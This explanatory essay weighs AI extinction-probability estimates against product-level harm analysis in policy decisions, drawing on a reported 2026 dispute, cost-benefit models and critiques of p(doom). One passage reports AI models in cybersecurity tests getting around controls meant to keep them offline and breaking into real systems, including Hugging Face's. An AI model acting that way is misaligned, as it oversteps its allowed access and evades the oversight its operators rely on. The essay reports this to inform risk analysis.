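# Existential-risk estimates and product-level harm analysis in decisions about AI

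## Two ways to judge the danger of AI

People in governments, companies and other organisations who make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) hear two kinds of reason to worry about it. One is an estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a disaster of similar size. This estimate covers AI as a whole and mostly concerns systems that nobody has built yet. The other is an analysis of the harm that a particular product, already in use or about to be released, can do to particular people when used in a particular way. Someone can accept both, and believe that a company's present chatbot is safe enough to sell while the research behind it may end in catastrophe. It is harder to settle which kind of reason should guide which decision, and a public quarrel in September 2026 was partly about that question.

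### The exchange of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned and explained why on the social network X. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) printed the main posts. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that senior staff express fears in private that they soften for the press. Coxon had spent three years on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, first at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people that improves its own design. *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) also reported this passage. *The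 AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested. Coxon therefore had little to gain from promoting the company.

Two people still at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making an AI system's behaviour and aims match what people want), put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads research on how to supervise AI systems as they grow more capable, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps in the next few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

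Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, rejected the warning on September 10. He said people easily get caught in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. He offered no probability of his own, but argued that the free market, cooperation across the industry and work with the government could reduce the harms. Michael was hardly neutral. He had led both the Pentagon's drive to adopt AI and its failed negotiations with Anthropic, which had asked for extra safeguards on military use of its models. The Pentagon refused, declared the company a threat to its supply chain, and ended up in court with it.

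Other critics wanted to know which systems Coxon meant. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon named no project that anyone could shut down, gave no example of executives ignoring a warning sign, and suggested no law. VandeHei and Allen conceded that outsiders cannot check such warnings, but thought it reckless to dismiss people who see models before the public does. Their point about access is reasonable, but seeing a model early provides good evidence of what it can do and much weaker evidence of what will happen to humanity.

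Some commentators agreed that AI is dangerous but objected to the focus on existential risk. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that talk of apocalypse distracts from data centres and AI in war. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, was more afraid of people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others.

Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* set out two readings of actual incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems in three tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The company at first attributed this mainly to its own operations,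 but in September, after finding a fourth case, it gave more weight to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

Coxon told *Wired* that the Hugging Face breach was part of the reason for speaking out. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, said the incidents so far have "generally been security incidents" and that better security practice may be the more attainable place to start. Dinaburg would not predict the future and admitted that alignment looks much harder than security work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less comfortable and expected thousands of coordinated agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) to eventually find a way in.

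### What "10%" can mean

A figure like Hubinger's is commonly called p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, add that many experts give no date and that there is no standard method for estimating p(doom).

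Two other terms have more precise definitions. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Grey and Segerie's examples of such a loss are AI systems that permanently disempower humanity and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. A global catastrophe, in the forecasting studies on AI, is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million people. This threshold also varies between authors. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it *affects* about a tenth of humanity, and they include the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million of nearly two billion people, well under a tenth.

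Extinction would be both an existential and a global catastrophe, but either kind of catastrophe can happen without the other. AI systems could permanently take control of the world without killing anyone, which would be an existential catastrophe but not a global one. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but humanity might recover from it. Because extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, a consistent person's probability of existential catastrophe is at least as high as their probability of extinction, and it may be many times higher.

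The September statements, beside two older estimates that Scribner collected from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, differ on nearly every term:

| Person | Outcome | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | within the next decade | above 10% |
| Coxon | AI kills "us all" | by the end of the decade | none ("could") |
| Marks | extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | in the next few years | none ("could") |
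| Amodei | a catastrophic outcome | none reported | 10–25% |
| Hinton | "doom", not further defined | none reported | 10–20% |

Hubinger and Hinton may disagree more than they appear to. Hubinger's estimate is for everyone dying within ten years. If Hinton's also covers loss of control, and at any date, he could consistently think extinction in the next decade quite unlikely. Surveys can also cover more than extinction. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes one that asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who answers 10% has included futures in which people go on living under the control of machines. Hinton puts little weight on the figures, and told CNN that anyone who offers them is "really just making a wild guess".

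The deadline in a risk estimate can change the estimate's meaning as much as the outcome can. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, another gives 10% within a hundred, and each thinks the risk is the same every year. If *h* is the yearly probability, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*. For that chance to be 90%, *h* must be about 1.05% for the first person and 0.105% for the second. The first person therefore thinks each year is about ten times as dangerous, and should expect about a 65% chance of extinction within a century. A constant yearly risk is a simplification. Many researchers expect the danger to rise once AI matches general human ability, so their estimates could be very different for a deadline shortly before that point and one shortly after it.

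### What a harm analysis contains

A product-level harm analysis is an assessment of the harm that a named AI system can do in a named use: to whom, how often and how badly, and what would reduce it. Its basic parts come from ordinary risk analysis. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, applied them to the September warnings in the form

R = H × E × V

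where R is the risk, H the probability of a hazard (the thing that does the damage), E the exposure (the value of whatever stands in its way) and V the vulnerability of what is exposed to that hazard. Two further items are worth listing separately, although the formula absorbs them. One is severity, or how bad the harm is for those it reaches. The other is the safeguards already in place, which lower either the chance of the hazard or the damage it does.

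*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) discusses an incident reported by CNN. In the spring of 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. In a product-level analysis, the hazard is a false statement in a machine-written report. The people exposed are the ship's crew, the forces sent to stop them and, if the conflict escalated, the populations of two nuclear powers. Their vulnerability depends on how readily commanders act on one report, and the severity ranges from a wrongful boarding to a nuclear war. The safeguards are any checks made on the report before the order to intercept. Several remedies follow almost directly,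 such as requiring a second analyst to confirm any machine-written finding from independent sources. Biddle argues that how a language model could end humanity "has remained vague" in the public debate, whereas this incident shows a traceable path to a war that might have done so. Product-level analysis can therefore address very large harms as well as small ones.

Benthall complains that the hazard in the extinction warnings is just "AI". The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, had narrowed it to unsupervised agents with dangerous tools, but Benthall still wanted to know how dangerous the tools were and how long the agents ran. In one popular story, AI helps someone design a virus that kills everybody. Benthall points out that the direct hazard in that story is the virus. Whether such a virus is feasible is a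 question for biologists, and public health institutions would be part of any defence against it.

The same story illustrates marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to what people could already do without it. Benthall supposes that somebody invents the virus at time *t* with AI agents, or a little later without them. The agents then only make the virus arrive sooner, and most of the danger would remain if they disappeared. Benthall also recognizes a deeper fear that AI will do something people could never have done without it, in which case all of the risk is marginal risk.

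Suppose a medical chatbot answers a million questions a year about drug doses and gets one in 10,000 dangerously wrong, and one in 20 people who receive a wrong answer act on it and come to harm. That is 100 wrong answers and five people harmed each year. If three of the same people would have come to harm by searching the web instead, the chatbot's marginal risk is two additional people harmed a year. If web search would have harmed eight, the chatbot reduces the risk, although it still harms five. The result depends heavily on what the chatbot is compared with. A developer who compares a new model with its rivals' latest models may find that it adds almost no risk, but if every developer does this, the total risk can climb steadily while each release looks harmless.

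### Three kinds of decision

Much of the September argument ran together decisions that call for different information.

Some decisions are about how much to spend on a danger. A government or a charity has a limited budget and must weigh AI against pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. It needs some idea of how likely and how large each danger is, and how much another million dollars would reduce it. Benthall's remark that people who fear engineered viruses ought to be alarmed about under-investment in epidemiology concerns this kind of decision.

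A legislature setting a general rule for an industry has a different problem. Biddle mentions a bill that would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems and a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to halt AI development. Days after Coxon's post, Amodei called for laboratories and countries to cooperate in pacing the most advanced AI, which involves the same kind of choice. A general rule binds companies that have done no harm and applies to systems that do not exist yet, so its supporters cannot rely on the record of one product. They also have to specify which systems the rule covers, and the term "AI" is too imprecise for that.

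The narrowest decision is whether to release or restrict one system. A company makes this decision before each launch, a regulator when it reviews a product, and a customer when it signs a contract. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, the company wanted extra safeguards on military use of its models, while Michael wanted software for "all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". Someone who accepted Hubinger's 10% estimate would still not know whether an intelligence analyst should use a language model to draft reports.

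People use the two approaches to answer different questions. A p(doom) is an answer to how likely it is that the development of AI, taken as a whole, ends in disaster. A harm analysis is an answer to what this system will do to these people in this use, and what would make it safer. Neither can simply stand in for the other, and writers on AI policy have drawn at least five conclusions about what decision-makers should do:

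- decide by the probability of catastrophe, because even a modest chance of losing everything outweighs most other considerations;
- keep extinction probabilities out of public policy, because nobody can support them well enough to justify the burdens that a law imposes;
- judge specific products by the harm they can do;
- take catastrophe seriously but replace the single probability with some other description of the danger;
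- combine forecasts of catastrophe with evidence about specific systems.

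## The case for deciding by the probability of catastrophe

People who want the probability of catastrophe to guide decisions about AI argue that everyone already relies on some probability, though they rarely claim to know it precisely. A government that spends nothing on preventing an AI disaster acts as though the danger were negligible or the spending useless, whether or not any official has written a number down. Once somebody writes one down, other people can ask where it came from and try to change it. *n=3 AI Risk Quick Math and Reasoning*, a post that summarises one conversation about AI risk, argues for sharing numbers for this reason. Its author had privately heard estimates from "rounds to 0%" to above 80%, all from people who seemed equally clever and well informed. Such a wide spread is a reason to distrust any single estimate, but nobody would have noticed the disagreement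 if everyone had only said they were worried.

Holders of this view also think it is useless to wait for proof, because nobody would be left to learn from an extinction the way engineers learn from a plane crash. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. He says the figure is not meant to be precise. He uses it to convey that several basic disputes about the future of AI remain open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. He concludes that AI development should be paused now.

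Irving's argument for acting early seems stronger than the 50% figure, and it does not depend on a probability anywhere near that high. Open disputes do not by themselves imply even odds. With three independent claims, each 50% likely to be true, the probability of disaster would be 12.5% if it required all three and 87.5% if any one were enough.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers reaches a similar practical conclusion, with much less conviction, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). After winning a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, Jacob Tsimerman immediately announced that he was moving to AI safety. He then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Gowers to advise it. Gowers had always worried more about climate change and still did not know how much to worry about AI, but he agreed because the stakes were so high. He reasons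 that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

The 0.1% here has to mean 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If it meant 0.1% of a 10% risk, the reduction would be 0.01 percentage points and would save about 800,000 lives in expectation. Either reduction would justify a research institute if mathematicians could achieve it, but Gowers doesn't estimate what they can achieve, and reports that Tsimerman expects an international treaty to do far more, at least in the short term.

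### The break-even test

Cost-benefit analysis expresses the same reasoning in money. Let Δp be the amount by which a measure lowers the probability of extinction, *N* the number of people at risk, and *v* the value of saving one life. The measure saves Δp × *N* lives in expectation, so it is worth its cost *C* if

Δp > C / (N × v)

Economists estimate *v*, the value of a life, from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use values of about that size. With eight billion people and $10 million a life, *N* × *v* is $80 quadrillion. A measure that costs $100 billion breaks even if Δp, the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, is 1.25 in a million.

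Eighty quadrillion dollars is several hundred times what the world produces in a year, and most of the world's people could not pay American prices for safety. But a lower valuation does not change the result much. At $1 million a life, a $100 billion measure is worth its cost if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by at least 12.5 in a million. If the US government counts only its own 330 million citizens, at the full $10 million each, the threshold is about 30 in a million. A government that accepts these values and rejects the measure as too expensive is in effect assuming that the measure would reduce the probability by less than that.

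The test depends on Δp, which is a property of the measure. A p(doom) only sets an upper limit on it, since no measure can remove more risk than there is. Four hypothetical measures, with all eight billion lives valued at $10 million each, show how far apart the two can be:

| Extinction risk without the measure | Share of the risk removed | Δp | Value of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | one millionth | 0.5 in a million | $40 billion |
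| 10% | one ten-thousandth | 10 in a million | $800 billion |
| 0.1% | one tenth | 100 in a million | $8 trillion |
| 1 in a million | all of it | 1 in a million | $80 billion |

If each measure costs $100 billion, someone who puts the probability of extinction at 50% should reject the one in the top row, while someone who puts it at 0.1% should pay for the one in the third row. The low p(doom) is enough to decide the question only in the bottom row, where even a measure that eliminated the risk would not be worth the price.

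Campaigners sometimes overlook the difference between the total risk and Δp, the part of it that a decision removes. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* asks whether readers would board a test flight if aircraft engineers gave it a 14% chance of crashing. The page reports 14% as the average chance that AI researchers give to very bad outcomes from superintelligence. A passenger who stays at home avoids the whole risk of the crash, so Δp equals the total risk. A government that funds safety research or requires companies to report accidents removes only part of the risk, and even a complete national ban leaves the risk from AI built in other countries.

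Δp is also hard to work out by adding up the dangers that a measure blocks. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate several routes to catastrophe, including AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, deliberate misuse by people, and careless deployment under competitive pressure. They warn that blocking one route does not resolve the overall risk, because others may remain and several may stem from the same weakness. Suppose the total risk is 10%, and four percentage points of it come from engineered viruses. Perfect protection against these viruses would lower the total by four points only if none of the futures it saved from them ended in disaster some other way. If half of them did, Δp would be two points.

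### How much would be worth spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones tries to calculate the right budget. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP) to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 the US economy produces per person in a year. Jones concedes that few people think the Covid spending was optimal. He uses the comparison mainly to show that ordinary methods for valuing safety also apply to extinction.

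In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption now and reducing a one-time risk of extinction at the end of a period. The best division satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where *s* is the share of income spent on safety, η the percentage fall in risk for each 1% rise in spending, δ the risk, and *V* the value of the person's remaining life, counted in years of consumption. A statistical life worth $10 million is about 180 years of average American consumption. With a risk of 1% and a cautious η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so *s* is a little under 2% of income.

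In the full calculation, η changes as spending rises. The baseline assumes a 1% risk over ten years, half of which spending could remove, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. On these assumptions, Jones finds it optimal to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The optimal share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is halved, or to 5.9% if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk.

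Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, including extinction risks from 0 to 2%. The optimal share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. As a rule of thumb, spending is worthwhile in the model when the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5 in the baseline), the number of years (10), and the value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, as a share of a year's GDP (0.6). The baseline product is 3. It would fall below 1, making the optimal budget zero, if the spending were a fifth as effective or if the extinction risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

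These numbers are large in large part because of how the model values death. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, another economic analysis, observes that most people would pay far more to avoid a 5% chance of dying than a 5% drop in consumption. They could absorb the drop by giving up the purchases they value least, but they would lose everything if they died. This part of the model is fairly orthodox. The estimate of how much spending would reduce the risk from superintelligence is much closer to a guess, since nobody has seen the effect of spending a year's GDP, or a hundredth of it, on the problem. Jones therefore tries a wide range of values for the effectiveness of spending, which shows how much the answer depends on it but not which value is right.

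In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, a stricter definition than the forecasting studies use. They derive a combined risk of about 1.85% per decade from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war). That gives an American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

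Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe might kill only five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount this by 7% a year, as though the whole benefit arrived at the end of the decade, and get $646 billion, well above the cost. They consider 0.5 points a better estimate of the reduction in risk. With that figure and less conservative assumptions about the value of life and the discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

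The package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points under the strict assumptions and about 0.025 under the milder ones. Under the strict assumptions, it would therefore not be worth its cost if the true reduction were half the assumed 0.1. The support for 0.1 is thin. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit everything known about this one, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the estimate easier to picture but adds no evidence for it.

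The evidence is also uneven across the three dangers. Pandemic estimates can draw on history. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. AI has no such record, and the paper calls its AI estimates the most speculative of the three. But AI safety research and governance work would make up little of the total cost, at most $10 billion over the decade. Even on the strict assumptions, that spending would be justified if it reduced the probability of catastrophe (Δp) by only about 15 in a million. If Ord's figure is spread evenly over the century, that is about one part in 700 of the decade's AI risk.

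Jones's baseline budget, by comparison, is about $4.4 trillion a year for a country of 330 million people, more than 4,000 times as much over the decade. The two results are compatible because Jones calculates what would be worth paying if governments could buy almost unlimited safety, while Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost of projects that could start now. The gap suggests that a shortage of useful projects may limit what a government can sensibly spend more than a low value on human life does.

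Neither result depends on giving weight to future generations. Jones gives them none in the baseline, and adding future people equal in number to those alive today raises the optimal share from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Shulman and Thornley estimate that Americans already alive would receive about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. They advise governments against relying on the strongest form of longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's long-run future deserves special priority. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice by living people becomes worthwhile. They mention cutting pensions and medical care to pay for measures such as sealed colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, a policy no democratic government could keep for long.

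### The comparison with Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that a person should live as a religious believer, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. Critics say arguments about extinction use the same trick, because a large enough loss outweighs every other concern even when its probability is minute. In a modern version called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands a wallet and promises an astronomically large benefit in return. If the victim thinks the promise is too unlikely to justify handing over the wallet, the stranger can always promise more.

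*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* accepts the objection for probabilities around one in a sextillion (10²¹), because people reason badly about such numbers. Anyone who acted on them would also have to consider every other equally far-fetched possibility. For example, the main effect of someone's life might be to make a stranger late home one evening, so that the stranger has a different child, who becomes the greatest benefactor in history.

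The usual reply is that estimates for AI, such as Hubinger's, are much larger than that. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would tell them there is a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats extinction as by far the most likely result of a rush to smarter-than-human AI. Even sceptics' estimates may be large enough. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* argues that a risk of 1 in 1,000 is an ordinary risk, and that worries about Pascalian reasoning start at around 1 in 10 billion.

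This reply addresses p(doom), but whether the case is a Pascal's mugging depends on the chance of making a difference. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a post from April 2026, makes this point against both sides. A person may think extinction has a 50% chance and still have almost no influence over it. The post holds that an individual's chance of averting catastrophe is not that small, but this claim needs an argument separate from any estimate of p(doom).

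For a $100 billion measure and eight billion living people, the break-even formula gives a threshold of 1.25 in a million, which is more than 10,000 times larger than 1 in 10 billion. A government applying the test to its own population therefore avoids Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit justifies the spending. The threshold falls to 1 in 10 billion only if the government also counts about a hundred trillion future people at full value, the kind of calculation Shulman and Thornley want to keep out of public policy. But for a gift of $1,000, the threshold is about 1 in 80 trillion even when counting only living people, so the formula can approve small donations that have almost no chance of mattering.

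A commenter on *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, the same post on another site, replied that refusing each tiny chance separately can be a mistake, because enough of them together may guarantee a gain. That holds when the chances are independent and there are many prizes to win, but extinction is a single outcome for everyone. If 10,000 donors each lower the risk by 1 in 10 million, together they lower it by 0.1 percentage points, which leaves a 99.9% chance that they made no difference. They have still saved eight million lives in expectation, and governments regularly pay for a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a disaster.

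A harder problem is that nobody can measure an effect of one in a million. An official who cannot tell a Δp of two in a million from zero probably cannot tell it from minus two in a million either, and a policy with large side effects could easily do that much harm.

### Measures that change other risks

Money spent on averting one catastrophe is not available for averting others. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that it may be wrong for a society to avert every catastrophe it faces, even if each project would pass a cost-benefit test alone. According to the American Economic Association's summary, each possible catastrophe is a background risk that affects how much the others are worth preventing. The costs also interact. If seven dangers each justified spending the 15.8% of GDP in Jones's baseline, the total would exceed the whole of GDP. A government therefore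 has to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war in one calculation, rather than approve every project that clears the threshold.

Pausing AI development could have much larger side effects than funding research. The Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator*, an interactive page based on a book called *If Nobody Builds It, Everybody Dies*, assumes that a pause would drive the work into secret laboratories and delay a safe superintelligence that could have reduced other existential risks. Its opening settings give a 99.7% chance of doom under a pause. That figure follows almost entirely from the assumptions that there are twelve secret laboratories, that each has a 38% chance of causing doom, and that their outcomes are independent. If the laboratories instead all had the same outcome, the total would be 38%. The concern about secrecy is still reasonable, and an estimate of Δp for a pause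 has to include it.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that a pause would never end. Investors take fright easily, the argument runs, and once the present flow of money stopped, it would be very hard to restart. wolajacy considers a future without superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk. But by the post's own account, computers would go on getting cheaper after the investment boom ended, which suggests a long delay and not a permanent stop.

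Even a temporary delay means people miss some of AI's benefits. Shulman and Thornley note that very cautious regulation could deprive living people of cures for diseases. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma*, Jones asked how large a one-time risk of extinction would be acceptable in exchange for much faster economic growth, and found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, a summary and extension of that paper for non-economists, also considers pausing to work on safety and getting growth from other sources. Both options weaken the case for accepting a high risk, because refusing it no longer means giving up all the benefits.

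About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If a safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, which is an extreme assumption, a one-year pause would lose 60 million lives. It would save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If the AI would prevent a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would be 0.075 points, still 600 times higher than for the $100 billion measure. The size of p(doom) matters a good deal here. To reach the 0.75-point threshold, a pause would have to remove about one sixty-seventh of the risk if p(doom) is 50%, as Irving estimates, but three-quarters of it if p(doom) is 1%. Giving weight to future generations would strengthen the case for delay, since they would lose little from a year's wait and everything from extinction. The interests of living people alone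 can justify spending on safety research, but they may not justify a long pause unless the danger is high or future people also count.

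## The case against using extinction probabilities in public policy

The break-even test needs an estimate of how much a measure would lower the risk of extinction, and nobody can measure that. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk itself are also unreliable. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, but they examine the ways a forecaster could justify a figure such as 10% and find that none of them works for AI extinction.

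### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a government acting on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, and that the explanation has to come from the forecaster. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because people can ignore them, but a government imposes the result of its forecast on everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open models, AI systems that anyone can download and run. The people and companies who benefit from these models would lose out immediately, and the government would have to justify the loss by pointing to a speculative danger.

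The argument concerns state power, so it does not apply to other uses of forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to academics forecasting extinction, and they think the results may help companies and other private decision-makers. A laboratory whose managers fear a catastrophe can delay its own model without first persuading the public.

Within government, the principle weighs heavily against a ban but much less against the $10 billion for AI safety in Shulman and Thornley's package, because a research grant doesn't prohibit anything, although taxpayers can still ask what they are paying for.

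### Where a probability could come from

Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that choosing the class always takes judgment. For car accidents, they suppose, the choice might shift the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events leave more room for judgment. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI extinction, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. None of these helps much with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligence and whether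 people would lose control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any on record. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physical assumptions to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust for a long period and cause world agriculture to collapse. Together, these estimates give a probability of global catastrophe. The method works because the system is purely physical. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

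A large dataset is not enough by itself to make an extinction estimate reliable. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, shows this with terrorism. Researchers compiled more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls follow a power law, in which the chance of an attack falls as a fixed power of the number killed. Extrapolating this pattern to the whole human population gives a chance of 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this number seriously. The pattern holds over three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers another seven. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period, and over seven orders of magnitude that difference changes the estimate by a factor of about 30 billion.

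In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, one reader points out another difference between AI and asteroids. Astronomers can first estimate the natural danger from an asteroid and then work out how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no natural danger to estimate, because people create it, and companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. A p(doom) therefore combines the danger with a guess about how people will respond. One forecaster might say 20% and another 2% only because the second expects governments to act in time. An official deciding whether to act cannot use either figure without knowing what response the forecaster assumed.

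A good theory could make up for a lack of past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a story in which Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds. Holmes can do this because he knows that the thief is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six busts, and assumes that the rest of the thief's behaviour is predictable. The closest equivalent in AI is a set of attempts to forecast how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as the human brain and then estimating how much the brain uses. Both the assumption and the estimate are less certain than the physics of asteroid impacts, and neither has any bearing on whether people would keep control of the AI.

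The remaining basis for an extinction probability is the forecaster's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They note that estimates in a 2022 tournament differed at least a hundredfold, even though participants had months to persuade one another. They thought the forecasters' written reasons resembled the speculation of any thoughtful person.

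When people know less about the subject, the format of the question can affect their estimates more than their beliefs about AI do. titotal cites surveys of college graduates by the Forecasting Research Institute. Asked for a percentage, the median respondent gave AI a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The institute then showed respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes most of the drop to anchoring, the tendency of people who are unsure to guess close to a number they have just seen. A poll in which the public puts the risk at 2% is therefore weak evidence that the public believes the risk is near 2%. Estimates from specialists who have thought about the question for years might change much less.

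### Whether the estimates run high

Averaging many guesses improves accuracy when their errors cancel, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the errors in estimates of extinction risk do. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and anyone who believes that has reason to think the change could be terrible. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. The forecasting community overlaps with the effective altruism movement, which gives much of its attention to existential risk. If a group of forecasters always favoured incumbents, a few elections would expose the bias, but nothing comparable corrects estimates of extinction.

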